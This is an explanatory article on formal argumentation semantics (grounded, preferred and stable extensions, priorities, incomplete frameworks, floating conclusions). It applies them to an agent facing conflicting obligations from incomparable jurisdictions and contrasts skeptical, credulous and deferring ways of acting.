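# Skeptical, credulous and deferring agents when rule sources have no complete order of priority

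## Conflicting obligations as a graph of arguments

Formal argumentation is a field of artificial intelligence and logic that studies how to reason from conflicting information. Researchers list the reasons for and against a conclusion, mark which reasons attack which, and compute which ones a reasoner can accept together. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, credits the approach to the philosopher John Pollock and the AI researcher Ronald Loui, who both published on it in 1987. Formal argumentation has become popular in the study of legal reasoning.

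The method also suits an agent, human or artificial, that answers to several rule sources. A rule source is any body or document that imposes obligations on the agent, such as a state, platform, developer or client. If a priority order determines which source prevails, a conflict between two sources has one outcome. But a priority order can be incomplete, leaving some sources incomparable, which means that neither ranks above the other and they do not rank as equals. If two incomparable sources impose incompatible obligations, formal argumentation can return several coherent sets of obligations instead of one. The agent can then act only on the undisputed obligations, choose one of the sets, or ask a human.

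### An agent under two jurisdictions

An agent manages customer records for a company that does business in two jurisdictions, J1 and J2. J1 obliges the agent to disclose the records, but J2 forbids disclosure. J1 and J2 are incomparable because no treaty, contract or instruction ranks one above the other or declares them equal. J1 also requires anyone who must disclose records to preserve them, and J2 requires the same of anyone who must withhold records. The company itself requires the agent to encrypt the records, and nobody disputes this rule.

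From these rules the agent can build five arguments:

- A1: J1 requires disclosure, so the agent ought to disclose the records.
- A2: J2 forbids disclosure, so the agent ought not to disclose them.
- A3: The agent ought to disclose (by A1), and whoever must disclose must preserve, so the agent ought to preserve them.
- A4: The agent ought not to disclose (by A2), and whoever must withhold must preserve, so the agent ought to preserve them.
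- A5: The company requires encryption, so the agent ought to encrypt them.

An argument is a chain of rules leading from the facts to a conclusion, which in these cases is an obligation. Prakken likens it to a tentative proof. New information can give rise to a counterargument, but the original remains an argument. His opening example is a dispute over whether a newspaper may report a cabinet minister's illness. One speaker relies on a principle that protects private life, the other on a principle that newspapers may publish whatever has public significance. Once both principles have been stated, with no reason to prefer either, the first speaker's conclusion is no longer justified, although he has withdrawn none of his premises. He can justify it again only by arguing that his principle has priority in this case.

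Legal and moral norms work like this because they are defeasible, meaning that they create a presumption that something else may overturn. Strict rules, such as those of deductive logic, cannot be overturned, so *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) allows priorities only among norms.

A3 and A4 are longer than the rest. *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations* (Beirlaen and Straßer, 2016) distinguishes two ways of getting an obligation out of a conditional norm. In factual detachment, the condition is a fact. For example, the agent holds records that fall under J1's rule, so it ought to disclose them. In deontic detachment, the condition is itself an obligation. For example, the agent ought to disclose, so it ought to preserve. Whether A3 holds therefore depends on whether the duty to disclose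 holds, not on whether anyone actually discloses anything.

### Who attacks whom

One argument attacks another when its conclusion contradicts the other's conclusion or a step on the way to it. A1 and A2 have contradictory conclusions, so they attack each other. A1 also attacks A4, because one step in A4 is the claim that the agent ought not to disclose. A2 attacks A3 in the same way. Beirlaen and Straßer define attack so that an attack on an argument is also an attack on every argument constructed from it. A3 and A4 attack nothing, since both conclude that the agent ought to preserve the records and no argument concludes the opposite. A5 neither attacks any of the other arguments nor is attacked by them.

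In a picture, the arguments are points and the attacks are arrows:

A1 ⇄ A2, A1 → A4, A2 → A3, and A5 with no arrows.

At this stage, priorities would determine which attacks succeed as defeats. In Modgil and Prakken's *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, an attack succeeds unless its target is the stronger argument. J1 and J2 are incomparable, so all four attacks succeed.

The conflict over disclosure could spread to A5, because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. "The agent ought to disclose" implies that the agent ought to "disclose or not encrypt". Combined with "the agent ought not to disclose", this implies that the agent ought not to encrypt. That argument would attack A5 and put the encryption rule in doubt. Beirlaen and Straßer work through an example of this form and block it with a second type of attack, in which the fact that nobody can both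 disclose and not disclose attacks any argument that relies on both duties. Nothing can attack that fact, so the spurious argument is rejected and the encryption duty survives. The five-argument graph omits such arguments because they would be rejected under every definition of an acceptable set given below.

### Contradictory and contrary conflicts

The dispute over disclosure is a contradictory conflict because J1 requires an act that J2 forbids, so whatever the agent does breaks one rule. Even an agent that does nothing withholds the records, which satisfies J2's rule and violates J1's.

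In a contrary conflict, the two sources require acts that the agent cannot both perform, though it can leave both undone. Suppose the records exist in a single copy, J1 requires the agent to store that copy on a server in J1, and J2 requires it to store the copy on a server in J2. The agent can obey one rule, or it can break both by storing the copy in a third country. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction, between an obligation that conflicts with a prohibition and two obligations that no agent can fulfil at the same time.

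Representing a contrary conflict in the graph takes one more step. Neither "store the copy in J1" nor "store the copy in J2" is the formal negation of the other, but they are incompatible because a single copy cannot be in two places. Beirlaen and Straßer allow such a fact to be used as a step in an argument. If the agent ought to store the copy in J1, and storing it there means not storing it in J2, then the agent ought not to store it in J2. That conclusion attacks the duty to store the copy in J2, and a parallel argument attacks the duty to store it in J1. The deadlock is then the same as the one between A1 and A2, so it does not show that an idle agent violates both rules here but only one in the disclosure case.

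Small differences in wording can move a conflict from one kind to the other. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024), which builds on Ross's 1958 classification, sorts conflicts by how far the regulated behaviours overlap. The behaviours may be the same, as in the records example, or one may entail the other. If J1 requires disclosure by e-mail and J2 forbids all disclosure, an agent that discloses the records by post breaks both rules, so the conflict is contrary.

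Contradictory and contrary conflicts both meet the traditional test for a conflict of norms, which is that nobody can comply with both norms. *A functional taxonomy of normative conflict* (1987) rejects that test as too narrow and says two norms conflict whenever one interferes with the intended functioning of the other. On that view, a mere permission in J2 to keep records secret would plausibly conflict with J1's duty to disclose them, although an agent could disclose them without violating J2. The records example does not depend on this wider definition, because its two rules on disclosure conflict even by the traditional test.

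### Sets of arguments that can stand together

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, showed that one can evaluate arguments without looking at their content. His argumentation framework is a pair, AF = (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is the set of ordered pairs in which the first argument attacks the second. For the records example:

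AR = {A1, A2, A3, A4, A5}

attacks = {(A1, A2), (A2, A1), (A1, A4), (A2, A3)}

Everything else follows from these two lines. The question is which subsets of AR a reasonable agent could accept as a whole.

A set is conflict-free if no member attacks another. The set {A1, A3, A5} is conflict-free, but {A1, A4} is not, because A1 attacks A4. This requirement is weak enough that {A3, A4, A5} also meets it, even though an agent that accepted this set would preserve the records based on a duty to disclose and a duty to withhold while accepting neither duty.

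Requiring a set to defend its members removes such sets. A set S defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of S. Dung calls such an argument "acceptable with respect to" S. A1 defends A3, because the only attacker of A3 is A2 and A1 attacks A2. A1 also defends itself against A2. But {A3, A4, A5} contains nothing that attacks A1 or A2, so it does not defend A3 or A4. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. Of the 32 subsets of AR, 16 are conflict-free and 10 are admissible.

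Dung then defines four kinds of extension. An extension is a set of arguments that an agent can accept together under a given standard, called a semantics.

A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. In the records example, nothing attacks A5, so every set defends it and every complete extension must contain it, which rules out the empty set. {A1, A5} is not complete either, because it defends A3 but does not contain it. The complete extensions are {A5}, {A1, A3, A5} and {A2, A4, A5}.

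The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. One can build it from the bottom up. Let F(S) be the set of arguments that S defends. Start from the empty set and apply F repeatedly until nothing changes:

F(∅) = {A5}

F({A5}) = {A5}

The first line gives the arguments that have no attackers. The second line adds nothing, because A5 attacks no other argument and so cannot defend A1 or A2. The grounded extension is therefore {A5}. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty.

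A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. The records example has two, {A1, A3, A5} and {A2, A4, A5}. An agent that follows the first discloses the records and an agent that follows the second withholds them, but both preserve and encrypt them. Dung proved that every framework has at least one preferred extension, although it may be the empty set.

A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. The set {A1, A3, A5} is stable because A1 attacks both A2 and A4, and {A2, A4, A5} is stable because A2 attacks both A1 and A3. {A5} is not stable because it attacks nothing. The stable and preferred extensions are the same in this example, but this is not always so. In *An introduction to argumentation semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin give the case of three arguments in a ring, each attacking the next. No stable extension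 exists there, and the only preferred extension is empty.

The conflict at the core of the records example has the same structure as an old example that Dung discusses, the "Nixon diamond", in which Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker and not a pacifist because he is a Republican. The two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty and there are two preferred extensions, each containing one argument. A1 and A2 attack each other in the same way, but the records example also attaches a further duty to each side and adds an argument outside the conflict. The pattern also occurs with less symmetrical sources. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) consider a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. They obtain one preferred extension in which the law's norms require it to call the police and another in which the norms of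 the family and the manufacturer forbid the call. Their system, Jiminy, has further means of choosing. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), its last resort is a set of context-sensitive rules about which stakeholder takes precedence. The records example has no such rule.

### Skeptical and credulous acceptance

Baroni and colleagues give the two standard ways to settle an argument's status when there are several extensions. An agent skeptically accepts an argument if the argument belongs to every extension, and credulously accepts it if the argument belongs to at least one. Under preferred semantics, the agent skeptically accepts only A5. A1, A2, A3 and A4 each belong to only one of the two preferred extensions, so the agent accepts them credulously but not skeptically.

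The two tests coincide under grounded semantics because there is only one extension, and again only A5 passes. Dung calls grounded semantics "skeptical" for this reason, so skeptical acceptance can mean membership in every preferred extension or membership in the grounded one. The two readings agree for the five arguments about the records, though Dung points out that they need not agree in general. Neither reading settles the status of the duty to preserve, which both preferred extensions support through different arguments.

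An argument can fail the skeptical test without being refuted. Baroni and colleagues call an argument "out" if an extension attacks it, and undecided if the extension neither contains nor attacks it. The grounded extension, {A5}, attacks nothing, so the duty to disclose and the duty to withhold are both undecided relative to it. An agent that stops there has not found that either jurisdiction's demand is void.

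An agent can credulously accept each of A1 and A2 but cannot act on both, so the full list of credulously accepted arguments cannot serve as a plan. To act, a credulous agent has to pick a single extension and keep to it.

A skeptical agent acts only on what is undisputed, so it encrypts the records and treats neither demand about disclosure as an established duty. A credulous agent picks either {A1, A3, A5} or {A2, A4, A5} and acts on every argument in that set. A deferring agent passes the conflict over disclosure to a human or an authority.

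## How a missing priority produces several answers

The records example has two preferred extensions only because nothing ranks J1 against J2. If either jurisdiction ranked above the other, the same five arguments would have one preferred extension, and a skeptical agent and a credulous agent would act the same way.

### From priorities to defeats

Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, define the step from priorities to defeats. Write X ≺ Y when argument Y is strictly preferred to argument X. Suppose that A attacks B by contradicting B′, which is either B itself or a shorter argument inside it. Then:

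A defeats B if and only if A ≺ B′ does not hold.

So an attack fails only when the attacker ranks strictly below the part of the argument that it contradicts. A2 attacks A3 by contradicting the duty to disclose, which is A1, so the relevant comparison is between A2 and A1. In the records example each of these arguments takes the rank of the jurisdiction whose rules it uses, which gives three possibilities:

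| Ranking | Defeats | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 above J2 | A1 → A2, A1 → A4 | {A1, A3, A5} | {A1, A3, A5} |
| J2 above J1 | A2 → A1, A2 → A3 | {A2, A4, A5} | {A2, A4, A5} |
| Unranked | A1 ⇄ A2, A1 → A4, A2 → A3 | {A5} | {A1, A3, A5} and {A2, A4, A5} |

When J1 ranks higher, both of A2's attacks fail. Nothing defeats A1, A3 or A5, so all three enter the grounded extension at the first step, and A1 keeps A2 and A4 out. When J2 ranks higher, the roles are reversed. With no ranking, neither A1 nor A2 ranks strictly below the other, so the attacks succeed in both directions and the conflict remains.

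Some attacks succeed whatever the ranking. Modgil and Prakken call an attack on a rule's applicability an undercut, and they treat it as independent of preferences. Suppose J2's statute exempts disclosures compelled by a foreign authority from its secrecy rule. An argument from that exception would defeat A2. A1 would then stand, and the agent could disclose the records without knowing how J1 and J2 rank. A missing priority therefore matters only where no exception in the rules removes the conflict.

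### A partial ranking settles less than it seems

Now add a contract between the company and a client. The contract ranks below J1, and nothing ranks it against J2.

- A6: The contract forbids disclosure, so the agent ought not to disclose the records.

A6 attacks A1 and A3, but both attacks fail because A6 ≺ A1. A1 attacks A6 and defeats it. A2 and A6 reach the same conclusion, so they do not attack each other, and the missing rank between the contract and J2 adds no defeats. (A6 could also trigger J2's preservation rule, but the resulting argument would share A6's status throughout, so the graph omits it.) The defeats are:

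A1 ⇄ A2, A1 → A4, A2 → A3, A1 → A6, and A5 with no arrows.

The preferred extensions are {A1, A3, A5} and {A2, A4, A5, A6}. A6 is in the second even though J1 ranks above the contract. Only A1 defeats A6, and A2 defends A6 by defeating A1. Under grounded semantics, A6 is undecided, like A1 and A2.

Telling the agent that J1 prevails over the contract settles the outcome if those are the only two sources. To get rid of A6 in the larger graph, the agent also needs J1 to rank above J2. A6 doesn't affect disclosure in this example, because A2 already requires the agent to withhold the records. A6 would matter if the contract required anyone bound by its secrecy clause to notify the client of every request.

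### Equal rank, incomparability and ignorance

The split graph is the same whether J1 and J2 have equal rank, are incomparable, or are ranked in an order the agent doesn't know.

Modgil and Prakken's definition treats these situations alike. They derive strict preference from a weaker relation, ⪯, so that X ≺ Y holds when X ⪯ Y holds and Y ⪯ X does not. Since ⪯ holds in both directions between equal arguments and in neither direction between incomparable ones, neither argument is strictly preferred in either case, and both attacks succeed. An agent that does not know the order also has no strict preference to enter, so it draws the same arrows.

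Adding a third source can show whether two sources are equal or incomparable. If J1 and J2 were equal, anything below J1 would also be below J2, provided that rankings are transitive. The contract ranks below J1 but is unranked against J2, so J1 and J2 cannot be equal in that example. Another test is to raise one side, for example by supposing that J1 passes a new disclosure statute that overrides its old one. The new statute would prevail over J2's rule if the old statute and that rule were equal, but might still be unranked against it if they were incomparable.

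When an order exists but is unknown, the agent can find out whether it supports {A1, A3, A5} or {A2, A4, A5}, and picking the unsupported set is a mistake. Between incomparable jurisdictions, no hidden order makes either choice mistaken, so the agent needs to ask a human different questions in the two cases.

### Filling the gap in every possible way

One way to reason with a missing rank is to try every way of filling it in and compare the results. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (Bienvenu and Bourgaux, 2020) studies this for databases whose entries contradict one another. In the paper, a priority relation is total if it ranks every conflicting pair, and a completion is a total priority relation that keeps the existing rankings and contains no cycles. The results also apply to obligations if we treat each obligation as an entry and each incompatible pair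 as a conflict. The records example has two completions, J1 above J2 and J2 above J1, and only A5 belongs to both outcomes.

Here the duties that survive every completion are the same as those in the grounded extension. That is not always so. Return to the single copy of the records that J1 and J2 each require the agent to store on their own territory, and add two rules:

- The contract requires storage in a third country.
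- An office rule forbids the use of servers in that third country.

J1 and J2 both rank above the contract, which ranks above the office rule, but J1 and J2 are not ranked against each other. An example in Bienvenu and Bourgaux has this structure. The duties from J1 and J2 defeat each other, both defeat the contract's duty, and that duty defeats the office rule. Every rule has a defeater, so the grounded extension is empty, and the missing rank between J1 and J2 leaves even the office rule undecided. Yet the office rule would stand whichever way the agent ranked J1 and J2, because the duty from the higher-ranked one would defeat the contract's duty.

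A preferred extension can also match no completion. Suppose the office rule is removed and the contract ranks below J1 only. The client also instructs that the copy be stored on the client's own server, which is in the third country, and this instruction ranks below J2 only. All other conflicting pairs are unranked. The three preferred extensions are now to obey J1, to obey J2, or to obey the contract and the client together. The third is possible because the client's instruction defeats J1's rule and the contract's duty defeats J2's, so each protects the other.

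No completion supports that third set. If J1 ranks above J2, the client's instruction can prevail only by ranking above J1. But J2 ranks above the instruction, so the ranking would be circular. Ranking J2 above J1 creates a similar circle through the contract. The set remains unsupported even if the true order allows ties.

Bienvenu and Bourgaux state the general point in terms of stable extensions, which are the same as the preferred ones when all conflicts are between pairs and run both ways before priorities apply. Every outcome that some completion supports is a stable extension, but some stable extensions may not be supported by any completion. The stable extensions and the supported outcomes are the same when the priorities come from numerical scores, in which case an unranked pair is a tie. An agent that knows a true order exists has a reason to discard the third storage plan, since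 no completion supports it. If the sources are truly incomparable, the circle is no objection to the plan, because nobody claims that the rules have a complete order.

Resolution-based grounded semantics applies a similar idea directly to the graph. A resolution removes one arrow from each two-way attack. *Making Use of Advances in Answer-Set Programming for Abstract Argumentation Systems* (2011) defines the semantics as computing the grounded extension for every resolution and keeping the results that contain no smaller result. In the records example this yields {A1, A3, A5} and {A2, A4, A5}. In the example with the office rule, it yields two sets that both contain that rule. With the contract and the client's instruction, it yields only the empty set. This is because the method tries all combinations of arrows, including the circular one in which J1 defeats J2, J2 defeats the client's instruction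 and the instruction defeats J1. That combination leaves nothing undefeated, so its result is the empty set, and the other results are discarded because they contain it. The semantics uses only the arrows, so it cannot exclude combinations that no ranking could produce.

Incomplete argumentation frameworks are a more general model of ignorance. In *Credulous and Skeptical Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, Baumeister, Neugebauer and Rothe (2018) divide arguments and attacks into definite and uncertain ones. They define a completion as an ordinary framework that includes or leaves out each uncertain element. An argument is possibly accepted if it passes the chosen test in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if it passes in all of them. The test may be credulous or skeptical, so there are four kinds of acceptance.

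This model suits an agent that does not know whether J2's statute covers its records, but it works less well when the ranking of J1 and J2 is missing. Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot express an attack that certainly exists but whose direction is unknown. If the agent marked all four attacks in the records example as uncertain, it would get 16 completions. Two correspond to strict rankings of J1 and J2, and one to a tie. The other 13 correspond to no ranking, including the one with no attacks, in which the agent ought both to disclose and to withhold.

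### When the ranking is complete

A complete ranking of sources guarantees a single answer only under some ways of comparing arguments. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, examine norms with numerical ranks. Their main example is the Order Puzzle. In winter, a Captain orders that the heating be on, a Major orders that the window stay closed, and a Colonel orders that the window be open whenever the heating is on. These orders have ranks 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

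One argument goes from winter to heating to an open window, using norms of rank 1 and 3. The opposing argument, for a closed window, uses only the Major's norm, which has rank 2. The last-link principle compares the final norm in each argument, so the open window wins because 3 is higher than 2. The weakest-link principle compares the lowest-ranked norm in each, so the closed window wins because 2 is higher than 1. Even though the officers are completely ranked, the soldier still needs a principle for comparing chains of orders.

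Liao and colleagues prove that three known procedures for applying ranked norms correspond to ways of building the defeat graph, under stable semantics:

- Greedy repeatedly applies the highest-ranked applicable norm that causes no contradiction. It matches the weakest-link principle and yields heating on, window closed.
- Reduction guesses a set of obligations, treats every norm triggered by that set as unconditional, and checks whether Greedy returns the same set. It matches the last-link principle and yields heating on, window open.
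- Optimization selects the highest-ranked norms that can be obeyed together before working out what follows from them. It matches the weakest-link principle with additional defeats, and yields only the closed window.

All three theorems require a total order without ties, as Liao and colleagues state. In their counterexample, two norms have rank 1 and two have rank 2, and Greedy returns two extensions while the weakest-link graph returns three. They leave orders with ties for later work. The theorems therefore do not cover incomparable jurisdictions, which numerical ranks cannot represent.

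Liao and colleagues' condition for defeat, which requires the attacker to rank at least as high as its target, would also cause a problem if applied to incomparable sources. When ranks are numbers, ranking at least as high is the same as not ranking lower. But when two arguments are incomparable, neither ranks at least as high as the other, so neither attack would succeed. Because Liao and colleagues define conflict-free sets by defeats, A1 and A2 could then belong to the same extension. Modgil and Prakken avoid this in two ways. Their condition lets both attacks succeed, and they define conflict-free sets by attacks.

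Even a total order can leave several answers under Reduction. In an example with the same structure as one from Liao and colleagues, a norm of rank 1 requires an agent to log a request, and a norm of rank 2 forbids logging it. A norm of rank 3 requires whoever must log the request to report it, and a norm of rank 4 requires whoever must report it to log it. An agent that begins with the prohibition never triggers the two higher-ranked norms. An agent that begins with both logging and reporting has a rank 4 norm in favor of logging, which outranks the prohibition. Both positions are stable. In another example, with six norms of different ranks, Reduction returns no extension at all. Multiple answers can therefore result from norms that support each other in a loop, as well as from missing priorities.

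### How fast the answers multiply

A pair of arguments that attack each other, as in the Nixon diamond, has two preferred extensions and three complete ones. The third is the empty set, which Baroni and colleagues interpret as abstaining from a decision. If an agent faces n such conflicts with no attacks between them, every outcome of one conflict combines with every outcome of the others:

preferred extensions = 2ⁿ, complete extensions = 3ⁿ, grounded extensions = 1

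For n = 10 that is 1,024 preferred extensions and 59,049 complete ones, but still a single grounded extension.

Suppose all ten conflicts are between J1 and J2. Only two of the 1,024 preferred extensions follow the same jurisdiction on every question, and ranking one jurisdiction above the other throughout would select one of those two. The remaining 1,022 follow J1 on some questions and J2 on others. They are coherent by the graph's standard, and they would be legitimate if the ranking could vary from rule to rule.

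Large numbers of extensions do not by themselves make an agent slow. When the conflicts are independent, it can examine ten small graphs separately and never list the 1,024 combinations. The difficulty comes from graphs in which the outcome of one conflict affects the next. Complexity theory measures how the work grows in the worst case as graphs get larger. The table gives the results that Baumeister and colleagues collect and extend for a single argument, both for a known graph and for an incomplete framework:

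| Question about one argument | Known graph | Accepted in some completion | Accepted in all completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in the grounded extension? | in P | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is it in some preferred extension? | NP-complete | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

A problem in P has an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the graph. Grounded acceptance is in P because the agent can build the grounded extension from the bottom up. The agent can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem or a proposed counterexample to a coNP-complete one, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds either quickly. To accept an argument credulously, the agent has to find one admissible set that contains it. Skeptical preferred acceptance is harder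 still, since every admissible set without the argument must be part of a larger admissible set. The classes Π₂ᵖ and Σ₃ᵖ contain problems with such nested searches, with one more layer in Σ₃ᵖ.

Conflicts between directly incompatible duties are somewhat easier to compute with than the general case. Bienvenu and Bourgaux prove that when every attack is mutual before priorities apply, all preferred extensions are stable, which lowers the complexity of skeptical acceptance to coNP. They also find that checking whether the priorities leave exactly one stable extension is coNP-complete in their databases, while checking whether all completions of the priority order lead to the same outcome takes polynomial time. An agent could therefore test quickly whether its partial ranking already settles everything a full ranking would.

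Finding one coherent set can also be quick. Bienvenu and Bourgaux describe a greedy procedure that repeatedly takes an entry with no higher-ranked rival left to consider and adds it if it contradicts nothing chosen so far. The result always matches some completion. A credulous agent can use this procedure when any defensible set will do, but it doesn't show whether a particular duty belongs to every set.

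In *Comparison Criteria for Argumentation Semantics*, Doutre and Mailly suggest that an agent use complete or grounded semantics if skeptical preferred acceptance takes too long to compute. Both give the same skeptical answers, because the grounded extension contains exactly the arguments that all complete extensions share. These answers can be computed in polynomial time, but they can omit duties that every preferred extension contains. In the storage example, the agent would no longer treat the office rule as established, although both preferred extensions include it.

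## What counts as undisputed: three forms of skeptical acceptance

A skeptical agent has to decide what counts as undisputed. In the records example the duty to encrypt plainly does, but the duty to preserve is harder to place. An agent can draw the line in three places:

- Under the grounded policy, it accepts the conclusions of the arguments in the grounded extension.
- Under the shared-argument policy, it accepts the conclusions of the arguments that belong to every preferred extension.
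- Under the shared-conclusion policy, it accepts whatever every preferred extension supports, even if the supporting arguments differ.

Let G be the grounded extension, E1 to En the preferred extensions, and concl(S) the set of conclusions of the arguments in S. The policies then accept, from left to right:

concl(G) ⊆ concl(E1 ∩ … ∩ En) ⊆ concl(E1) ∩ … ∩ concl(En)

The left-hand inclusion holds because every preferred extension contains the grounded one. The right-hand inclusion holds because if an argument belongs to every extension, then every extension supports its conclusion. Both inclusions can be strict.

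### An argument that survives either outcome

Suppose the company also has rules on when to close a case about a request for records. The agent can now build two more arguments:

- C: No source governs these records, so the agent ought to close the case.
- D: A case stays open unless something justifies closing it, so the agent ought to keep the case open.

A1 and A2 both defeat C, because each relies on a source that does govern the records. C defeats D by offering a justification for closing the case. D does not defeat C, because D applies only when no such justification exists. Leaving out A3, A4 and A5, the defeats are:

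A1 ⇄ A2, A1 → C, A2 → C, C → D

Every argument has a defeater, so the grounded extension is empty. The preferred extensions are {A1, D} and {A2, D}, because whichever jurisdiction prevails, its argument defeats C, which leaves D standing. An agent on the shared-argument policy so keeps the case open, while an agent on the grounded policy has no established duty either way. Like D, the office rule in the storage example was in every preferred extension but not in the grounded one.

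Baroni, Giacomin and Guida use a graph of this shape in *Towards a Formalization of Skepticism in Extension-based Argumentation Semantics* (2004) to compare how cautious the two semantics are. The semantics differ on C as well as D. Grounded semantics leaves C undecided, but every preferred extension attacks it, so an agent following the shared-argument policy can reject the case for closing.

The shared-argument policy accepts more than the grounded extension does, but an agent following it accepts D without accepting either of the arguments that defend it. The set {D} is not admissible, since nothing in it attacks C. If someone asks why the case is still open, the agent can only reply that the argument for closing it fails whichever jurisdiction prevails. The grounded extension avoids this problem because it defends all its members.

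A simpler kind of caution would be to delete both sides of a deadlock and reason from what is left. That fails here because, with A1 and A2 gone, C has no defeater. The agent then closes the case on the ground that no source governs the records, when in fact two do. Prakken (2002), in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, finds this fault in an earlier system by the philosopher John Horty, which discards two equally strong arguments as soon as they conflict. In Prakken's example, Dixon is a Quaker and a Republican who lives in Chicago. Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, pacifists have no guns, and people in Chicago do, though this last rule is weaker than the one about pacifists. If the reasoner drops the argument that Dixon is a pacifist, no argument opposes the conclusion that he has a gun, even though on one coherent view of the evidence he has none.

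David Makinson and Karl Schlechta called such arguments "zombies" in 1991, because they can stop a reasoner from accepting other arguments even though the reasoner does not accept them. Disputed arguments stay in the graph under all three skeptical policies, so a reasoner following any of these policies does not conclude that Dixon has a gun.

### Conclusions that float

A3 and A4 both conclude that the agent ought to preserve the records, but no preferred extension contains both. Makinson and Schlechta named a conclusion of this kind a floating conclusion: every extension supports it, but by different and mutually conflicting arguments. With C and D added to the records example, the policies give these results:

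| Duty | Grounded | Shared-argument | Shared-conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the records | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Keep the case open | not accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Preserve the records | not accepted | not accepted | accepted |
| Disclose, or withhold | not accepted | not accepted | not accepted |

Researchers have disputed since 1987 whether a skeptic should accept floating conclusions. According to Horty's *Skepticism and floating conclusions* (2002), the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg raised the issue after a talk on a theory by Horty, Richmond Thomason and David Touretzky. Like grounded semantics, that theory produced a single set of accepted arguments. Ginsberg's counterexample extends the Nixon diamond. Nixon is a Quaker, so he is a dove, and he is a Republican, so he is a hawk. Doves and hawks both hold extreme views on the use of military force, so Nixon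 is politically extreme either way.

A single set of arguments cannot support that conclusion. The two lines of reasoning conflict, so the set cannot contain both, and choosing one would be arbitrary. If it contains neither, it has no argument for the conclusion that Ginsberg thought obvious. Makinson and Schlechta inferred that any theory of this type is mistaken. In *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance* (1992), they again hold that a skeptic should look for common conclusions rather than common arguments.

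They also report that, under a weak technical condition, no method that gives each argument one of a fixed number of labels (such as accepted, rejected and undecided) always gives the same answers as comparing the extensions. The records example suggests why. A3 and A4 are both undecided. Suppose two further arguments start from J1's duty to disclose and conclude that the agent ought to notify an auditor. They are also undecided, but the extension that follows J2 contains neither, so the duty to notify does not float. The labels are the same in both cases because they do not record which side of the conflict an argument depends on. Mao and Zhou's *The Cause and Treatments of Floating Conclusions and Zombie Paths* disputes that the single-set theory is beyond repair and proposes a minimal revision.

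### Horty's yacht

Horty replies that a skeptic may reasonably refuse floating conclusions. He imagines that both his parents are certain to die within a month and that each has half a million dollars. He wants to reserve a yacht with a large deposit, which he will lose unless he inherits at least half a million dollars in time to pay the balance. His brother writes that Father will leave everything to the brother and Mother everything to Horty. His sister writes that Mother will leave everything to the sister and Father everything to Horty. Both siblings are extremely reliable, and he can't check with anyone.

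Each letter has its own extension, and Horty inherits half a million dollars in both. Under the shared-conclusion policy, he should pay the deposit. Horty thinks he should not. One of the letters must be wrong, so it is easy to imagine that both are, with Father's money going to the brother and Mother's to the sister.

Horty then asks what would happen if only the brother had written. With a reliable letter and no contrary evidence, he could reasonably expect the money. If the sister's letter then lowers his confidence at all, a floating conclusion is less secure than one supported by a single unopposed argument. Any such difference is enough for Horty's argument, because a skeptic can then set a standard that admits the more secure conclusions and excludes the floating ones.

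Horty considers two objections, one of which is that each letter makes two separate statements. If the reasoner may accept one half of a letter without the other, there are four extensions, and in one of them Horty inherits nothing. The troublesome conclusion then no longer floats, because it doesn't hold in every extension. Horty calls this "wishful formalization", in which the modeler adjusts the input until the logic gives the desired output.

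The objection matters for rule sources because legislators also choose how to divide their rules. Suppose J1's statute has the single rule "disclose the records and preserve them", and J2's has the single rule "withhold the records and preserve them". The duty to preserve is then a floating conclusion. If each statute instead puts preservation in a separate rule, nothing attacks either preservation rule, and even an agent on the grounded policy accepts the duty. Splitting the rules therefore has the opposite effect from splitting the letters, which removed a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) shows the same structure in propositional formulas. Given "p and q", "not p and q", and "s", every largest consistent subset implies q, but only s is a member of them all. An agent that reads statutes therefore needs a consistent way of dividing them into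 rules before it determines what is undisputed.

The other objection is that the stakes matter. If the deposit were one dollar, many people would pay it based on the two letters. Horty replies that such logics would then have to sort conclusions into several grades of support instead of two classes, with floating conclusions in a lower grade. According to the encyclopedia, in 1994 he had already linked acceptance to the consequences of being wrong.

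The case for floating conclusions assumes that at least one extension is correct. Given that premise, it follows a familiar inference: if B or C is true, and each implies A, then A is true. Horty sees no reason why a skeptic must grant the premise. Each extension is the view of some credulous reasoner, and they could all be wrong.

For an agent under J1 and J2, the premise holds if one jurisdiction ranks above the other but the agent doesn't know which. The duty to preserve then stands whichever one ranks higher. If the jurisdictions are incomparable, the premise needs some other support.

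### Hidden assumptions

Prakken accepts many of Horty's verdicts but denies that they count against drawing floating conclusions. He thinks the examples contain assumptions that the formal version leaves out. In his retelling of the inheritance case, each sibling has spoken to both parents. Readers tacitly assume that people tell the truth about their intentions, but this assumption fails once a parent has told two children different things. When the model includes the assumption and this exception, some extensions leave the investor with nothing, so no floating conclusion arises.

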